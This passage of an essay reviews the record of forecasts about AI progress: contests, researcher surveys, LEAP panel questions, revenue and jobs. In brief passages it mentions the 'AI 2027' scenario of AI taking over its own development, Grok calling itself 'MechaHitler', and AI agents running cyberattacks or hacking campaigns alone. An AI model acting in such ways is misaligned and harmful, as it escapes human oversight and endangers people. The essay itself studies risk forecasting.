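| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Shortly before the 2025 event, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had achieved a gold-medal score. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so that July.

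The tournament asked in which year AI would win gold. Treated as a yes-or-no question about whether it would happen by July 2025, the forecasts have these Brier scores:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are poor, because the worst possible score is 1 and an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts did slightly better, but they also considered the event very unlikely.

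But a single bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. If exactly one does, the forecast for that event scores 0.95, but the average over all 43 is about 0.02, which is excellent.

The four AI results together are stronger evidence, though how much stronger depends on whether they were separate surprises. If they were independent, the superforecasters' own numbers imply that the chance of all four was:

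0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would occur. This assumes the outcomes were independent, but the same improvements in language models raised performance on all four measures. If the outcomes tended to occur together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress in either case, but their four errors may have come from one large mistake.

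### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the experts had no real advantage. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the third percentile of the tournament.

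The experts' lead in AI did not carry over, partly because forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less so.

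Individual participants also did no better than predicting no change or extending the current trend, neither of which requires knowledge of the subject. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than predicting no change, but it was not more accurate than extending the trend. The median can't correct an error that most forecasters share, such as the one they made on AI.

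The Institute explains that these simple rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A trend line might still have missed the Olympiad result, because an event that has never happened has no trend to extend. A forecaster has to choose a related quantity, such as scores on easier problems, and decide what level would be enough for gold.

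Trend extrapolation would have been more useful for the cost of training AI. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but a 2023 leak put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million, as Astral Codex Ten reported. *Language models surprised us*, by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper in Planned Obsolescence, gives the 2030 predictions of both superforecasters and experts as only $100 million to $180 million. Even $180 million would mean growth of only about 16% a year from GPT-4's cost in 2023, while doubling every year would bring the cost to about $8 billion by 2030. A reader who checked the full tournament report found that the experts had started with much higher forecasts for 2030 and lowered them after discussion, so persuasion probably made the forecasts worse in this case.

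Trend extrapolation also did well at predicting AI's forecasting ability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results close to that prediction, from a test that directly compares AI with the best human forecasters.

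### Near-term accuracy and the distant future

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, from AI or anything else.

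Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If worried and unworried people make similar short-run forecasts, they will get similar scores, and we can't use those scores to tell who is right about 2100. Neither group moved much towards the other's view after four months of discussion.

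Some of the remaining questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that there is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Steinhardt's contest and the MATH test

In August 2021, ten months before the tournament, Steinhardt used money from Open Philanthropy to launch his contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would achieve on each of four tests by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

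| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were furthest off on the two tests of language models. They had considered a score of even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. But they expected too much progress on the last test, which measures reliability rather than ability.

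The MATH result shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the deadline. The best published score was about 7% when the contest began, and it stayed there until Google published its Minerva model, one day before the deadline according to Planned Obsolescence. If Google had waited two more days, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. Extrapolating from past scores would have done no better, since the test's creators had observed that scores rose very slowly as models grew.

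The forecasters also underestimated progress over a longer period. In 2021 they predicted 52% accuracy on the MATH dataset for June 2025, which Steinhardt found remarkably high. Models nearly reached that level three years early. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the result of the Metaculus forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

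In July 2022, after this surprise, Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following year, and this time the results fell near the middle of his range for both MATH and MMLU. The tournament's superforecasters were slower to adjust. In their first round they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that he thought they had missed the Minerva result, and that the experts may have done better partly because they had seen it in time.

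Steinhardt also changed his mind about AI experts. In 2022 he had thought they forecast less accurately than professional forecasters, mainly because of what colleagues told him in hallway conversations. But when experts wrote down probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be accurate, they seemed to do better than the superforecasters. This suggests that prominent researchers' casual remarks, which journalists often quote as predictions, are a poor guide to what those researchers would forecast after some thought.

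### The researchers' surveys of 2016 and 2022

Most AI researchers never enter a forecasting contest, so the best record of their expectations comes from two surveys that Katja Grace ran at AI Impacts, in 2016 and the summer of 2022. Each time, she surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and asked about the same 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each milestone, respondents gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it.

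Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the two surveys in June 2023.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 740 |
| Milestones reached earlier than the median forecast | 6 | 9 |
| Milestones reached later, or overdue | 6 | 0 |
| Outcomes outside the researchers' 90% range | 1 | 8 |

The later survey was clearly worse, even though its respondents had six more years of evidence. Some of them gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, the median researcher in 2022 expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but an AI system had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019. The researchers expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey ended. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about whether AI had reached two further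 milestones, but counting them would make the 2022 survey look even worse.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a comfortable distance from the present instead of working out a date. In 2016, respondents predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was correct. In 2022, when that was only months away, respondents said 2025. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. The 2016 respondents also gave inconsistent answers when Grace changed the wording. They expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but every occupation only by 2138.

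The 2016 survey was also less accurate than Alexander's count of six early and six late milestones suggests. Planned Obsolescence points out that progress in games and robotics was slower than the researchers expected, while progress in language and programming was faster. Anyone using the survey to forecast the effects of language models would therefore have expected them too late. Several of the longest forecasts could not yet be judged in 2023. For example, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037.

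### Mathematics and science in 2025 and 2026

Both dates were much too late. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for the method, but they don't dispute that AI can now produce such results. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

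Benchmarks rose just as quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, went from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In September 2026 a model from OpenAI scored 97.6% on a revised version of its hardest tier, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Progress in the natural sciences is harder to judge. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. But nobody yet knew what the system did, and a biologist said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that a team in Copenhagen had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). A computer can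 check a proof at once, whereas checking a biological discovery takes laboratory work. That difference probably helped AI advance faster in mathematics, and it makes forecasts about mathematics easier to score.

On the scale used for the earlier forecasts, the main predictions about ability come out as follows.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: AI writes a good high school essay in 2023 | It did | Right | |
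| 2016 survey: AI proves publishable theorems in 2066 | It did so by 2026 | Wrong | Date |
| 2021 contest: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Wrong | Size |
| 2021 contest: 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 | 67.5% | Partly right | Size |
| 2022 survey: AI proves publishable theorems in 2037 | It did so by 2026 | Partly right | Date |
| 2022 tournament: Olympiad gold by July 2025 very unlikely | AI reached gold standard | Wrong | Date |

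The verdict on the 2037 forecast is generous. Unlike a university that relied on the 2066 forecast, one that planned for 2037 would at least have expected the change within the careers of its current staff.

### From ability to social effects

An error about what AI can do carries over into forecasts of what it will do to society. Let *a* be the probability that AI gains some ability by a given date. Let *s* be the probability of a social effect if it does, and *t* the probability of the same effect if it does not. Then:

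Probability of the effect = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *t*

Suppose universities have a 60% chance of abandoning take-home mathematics assignments if AI can win Olympiad gold, and a 5% chance otherwise (both figures are invented). A forecaster who gives AI a 2.3% chance of being able to win gold will estimate about a 6% chance that universities abandon the assignments, while one who gives it a 50% chance will estimate about 33%. The first forecaster may understand universities perfectly and still give them bad advice because of a low estimate of AI's ability.

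Okerlund and colleagues made this kind of error about translation in the Michigan report. They expected scientists to give up on language models because the translations would be poor. Their theory of how scientists behave was sensible, but the forecast was wrong because the translations became good. The opposite mistake is also possible under the formula. Researchers correctly expected machine-written propaganda to persuade people in trials, but many commentators then overestimated its effect on elections. Raising every forecast of social change because AI has improved faster than expected would repeat that mistake.

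During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a survey put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they put it at 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%, as Hadshar reports. So doubts about AI's abilities explain part of the superforecasters' low estimate. But the experts' figure was still six times higher under the same assumption, so the two groups also disagreed about what such an AI would do.

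*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that these surprises make every other AI risk worse, because institutions have less time to prepare than they thought. That concern is reasonable for language models. But the paper's broader claim, that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade, doesn't fit the 2016 survey's results on games and robotics, where researchers expected faster progress than occurred. A government that sped up all its plans equally would spend some of its money on preparing for robots too early.

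### What the tournament did not ask

These forecasts barely cover research, publishing or misinformation, the subjects of most of the earlier predictions. The tournament's focus on existential risk explains much of this gap, since a flood of poor scientific papers would not obviously make human extinction more likely. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy arrives too slowly. The tournament therefore combined questions about distant catastrophes with nearer-term ones about related dangers and technologies.

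Social effects are also harder to turn into questions with clear answers. A benchmark produces a published score, but "more misinformation" could mean more false posts, more people who see them or more people who believe them. The tournament came closest with a few economic questions for 2030, on topics such as labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of the American economy.

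The organisers could have asked better questions, such as whether language models would edit at least a tenth of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Kobak and colleagues later estimated the share at 13.5% or more, so the answer would have been yes. But their word-counting method did not exist in 2022, so a question writer would have had to trust that someone would invent a way to measure the share.

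## Have later forecasts repeated the same errors?

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how capable language models would become, and they put few numbers on the social effects. Since then, people who follow AI closely have become fairly accurate at predicting test scores. They have still underestimated adoption, at least when they measure it in money, and some have expected the public and the job market to react sooner than they did.

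### A survey about 2025

Starting in late 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most respondents came from the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results, which Epoch AI reported, therefore reflect how well people excited or worried about AI forecast, rather than how well the average expert does.

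| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

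The FrontierMath median is less impressive than it looks because, soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model that scored 24%. Anyone who answered later had only the remaining 17 points to forecast. On Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, some respondents called the test hard and did not extrapolate from the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking, so their forecasts reflected what they expected companies to publish as well as what they expected models to be able to do.

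The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. The weapons forecast was too low because many respondents doubted that a model could devise a new kind of threat, while OpenAI's definition also covered giving a novice meaningful help with a known one. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

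Respondents did worst on adoption. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey listed an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. With the correct figure, the forecast would probably still have been too low, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

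By contrast, respondents overestimated the public reaction. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third of the 421, made similar errors. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating AI's scores on nearly every test except FrontierMath, and forecasting revenue of $17 billion, which was far too low. This group, at least, no longer underestimated AI's abilities.

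### Todd's review of 18 months

Most forecasters still underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, as superforecasters had in the 2022 tournament. AI experts did better but were still too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

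The worst forecast again came from a survey of AI researchers. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

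Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, 32% by the end of 2026, was higher than most, but models had reached 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread small improvements on hard tests. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, someone who expects it to gain the same number of points in each later period forecasts 6%, 8% and 10%, while someone who expects it to keep doubling forecasts 8%, 16% and 32%. Doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but assuming it will continue has produced better forecasts when scores are low.

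Adoption also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. These two measures can grow at different rates, because heavy spending on programming agents by a few companies can raise revenue quickly even if most workers' habits change slowly.

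Forecasters have begun to correct for this too. For December 2026, Cotra predicted $110 billion of annualised revenue for three companies, and Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading developers. Todd now thinks the $225 billion forecast may be too high.

### The first year of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario had been very accurate about technology, published "AI 2027" with several co-authors. In this scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. In early 2026, members of the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

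For each number in the story, the team calculated how fast reality was moving compared with the story. If a test score at the end of a year stands where the story had it after eight months, the pace is 8/12, or 67%. They put the overall pace at about 65%, but that figure depends on how they combined the results. A plain average of the 15 numerical claims gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Because seven of the 15 concern computing power, the team first grouped the claims by subject so that computing power would not dominate.

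The team judged most of the claims without numbers to be on schedule. As in the story, companies advertised agents that could order a meal or book a trip, few people used them, and specialised coding agents spread quickly among programmers. The story's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most two months. The team was unsure about the claim that, unless users provoked them, chatbots would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed.

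The team was assessing its own forecast, but Todd reaches a similar view and cites a later estimate that AI abilities advanced at 70–90% of the story's pace. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. The story, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, gave its largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

These grades cover only the easy part of the story. Its most important claims are about AI automating AI research, starting in 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's expected dates moved later during 2025 and then slightly earlier.

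### Jobs

Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026, and Todd counts this as correct. Some prominent people disagreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had had no significant impact on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That headline is premature, because Amodei's period runs until 2030.

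Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, warned that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment rate in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used American survey data for June, July and August and found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

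This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that employment had fallen among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

Correct forecasts about jobs may also be partly due to luck. Someone who underestimates what the models can do and overestimates how quickly employers will replace people with them can get the right figure because the two errors cancel out. If that person later corrects only one of the errors, their next forecast could be badly wrong.

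| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ability* | | | |
| 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Right | |
| 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 82% | Partly right | Size |
| AI solves a famous open problem in about 2054 | Computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 | Wrong | Date |
| *Adoption* | | | |
| Three companies earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Partly right | Size |
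| AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Partly right | Size |
| *Social effect* | | | |
| 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem | About 0.6% | Partly right | Size |
| Graduates' unemployment is the highest in years in 2026 | No spike that summer | Wrong | Size |
| Unemployment reaches 10–20% by 2030 | No significant effect by mid-2026 | Not scorable | Period not over |

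### A standing panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began a larger project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks the same people for new forecasts every month for three years. Its sample of experts is much better than the tournament's. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

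Few of the panel's questions have come due. One question, whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, may resolve early. If the Institute counts the Navier–Stokes solution, the median expert's forecast of 60% would score 0.16. The quarter of experts with the highest forecasts gave at least 81% and would score 0.04 or better, while the quarter with the lowest gave 30% or less and would score 0.49 or worse.

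Experts also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026 their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model at 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

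The panel is learning, though slowly. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, members rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Experts who answered both times raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rating hardly changed.

For the outcomes that are hardest to measure, the Institute has had to ask experts to forecast opinion instead. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress, and the average expert answered 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but later corrected its report. As *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, the expected share of a panel that will choose a scenario is different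 from the probability of that scenario. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Its questions about harm are more concrete. In May and June 2026 the panel forecast whether an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance of one by then (0.62 × 0.5). Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

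### Suggestions from crowds and from language models

A panel can put numbers only on effects that somebody has thought of. Two newer methods try to widen the list.

One method is to have many people write short scenarios. Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators to imagine how generative AI might harm the news, then sorted the harms by theme and compared the groups. This method relies on differences between people rather than on one person's knowledge of AI, as Kokotajlo's does, since a reader may worry about something that would never occur to a developer. But people tend to name harms that matter in their own country and culture, so a crowd also misses some harms.

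The other method uses language models to suggest harms. Allaham and Diakopoulos gathered 17,590 articles from news outlets in 30 countries that mentioned negative effects of AI. They fine-tuned two models on these articles, each to produce one possible harm from a description of an AI system. They compared the results with those of GPT-4 and another general model, which had only an instruction to work from.

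The fine-tuned models' output covered all ten types of harm in the news sample, whereas GPT-4 produced nothing about the difficulty of recognising AI-generated content or the safety of vehicles and drones. Economic effects made up 25% of GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 10% in the news sample. However, 9–15% of the fine-tuned models' output did not describe negative effects.

The researchers tested the quality and variety of the suggested harms, not their accuracy. They judged none of the 1,934 suggestions implausible, so the quality test couldn't separate good warnings from poor ones. The lowest mark they gave, "somewhat plausible", went to suggestions such as the use of brain implants for mind control. The measure of variety also rewards a model for matching what journalists wrote about between 2020 and 2023, which could make the model worse at finding harms that nobody has reported.

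Researchers have tested the accuracy of language models on a different task, giving probabilities for questions that people have already written. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier. Alexander argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the open problem is how far the AI systems' success extends to less conventional questions, such as what would follow if some event occurred, a form that many questions about AI's social effects take.

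### More specific questions

Compared with the forecasts of 2019 to 2022, the new ones about society are far more specific.

| Subject | Earlier forecast | LEAP question | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Models will transform most occupations | Share of US work hours that generative AI assists in 2030 | 18% |
| Attachment | People may rely too much on human-like systems | Share of adults who use AI for companionship daily in 2030 | 15% |
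| Fraud | Models may make scams more effective | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion if AI progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid |
| Science | Models will help scientists explore the literature | Share of papers in three fields that engage with AI in 2030 | 30% |

Other forecasters have adopted the same practice. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that Visa or Mastercard will issue a rule on who pays when an AI agent makes a disputed purchase.

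But a precise question can measure something other than the effect people care about. The share of work hours that AI assists doesn't measure whether jobs have become better or worse. The FBI's total includes crimes committed without AI. The Institute tries to isolate AI's contribution by asking for losses under slow and rapid progress, but only one of those scenarios will happen, so nobody will be able to check the predicted difference between them.

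Precise wording can also exclude an important event. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

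None of the questions in the table cover false references in scientific papers, reviewers who hand their work to a model, beginners who lose the routine tasks they used to learn from, or accidents involving AI agents, all of which turned out to be important after 2022. Some of these would be easy to add. Researchers already estimate the share of invented references in biomedical journals, so a panel could forecast that share for 2028. Others would need a measure first, because nobody regularly counts how often people act on a chatbot's mistakes or how many believe a false story because a model wrote it persuasively.

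### Whether the record applies to more capable AI

Over the past two years, AI became able to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. This was a far bigger jump in ability than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, yet graduate unemployment did not spike. Employers, courts and voters take time to change, whatever a model can do. There is a similar gap between tests and practical tasks. By August 2026, AI systems had got perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), but Cotra was confident that none had organised a wedding for 100 guests, although plenty of people would pay for that. Cotra also warns that forecasters choose milestones that are easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. Forecasts based on tests will therefore tend to make the world look closer to transformation than it is.

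This record may be a poor guide to future systems because it describes AI used as a tool. Many of the delays occurred because a person had to decide to use a model, check its work or persuade an audience. A system that can run a business or a hacking campaign by itself removes some of those steps. AI that does AI research could also speed up progress in a way not seen in any earlier trend. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate such research by the end of the year. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

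The absence of such disasters so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 3% a year, the chance of seven years without one would have been 81% (0.97⁷). If it had been 0.3%, the chance would have been 98%. Seven years without a disaster therefore barely help to distinguish a serious annual risk from one a tenth as large, and they help even less if the risk grows with the systems' abilities.

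Each case is right about different effects. Since 2019, effects that needed only a willing user have tended to arrive faster or go further than forecasters expected, including AI companies' revenue, emotional attachment to chatbots, and cyberattacks in which AI does most of the work. Effects that required voters, employers or whole institutions to change have mostly been smaller or later. This pattern is a reasonable guide to more capable systems as long as they depend on the same people and institutions. It gives no reason to expect a delay where a single user, or an AI agent acting alone, can cause harm.
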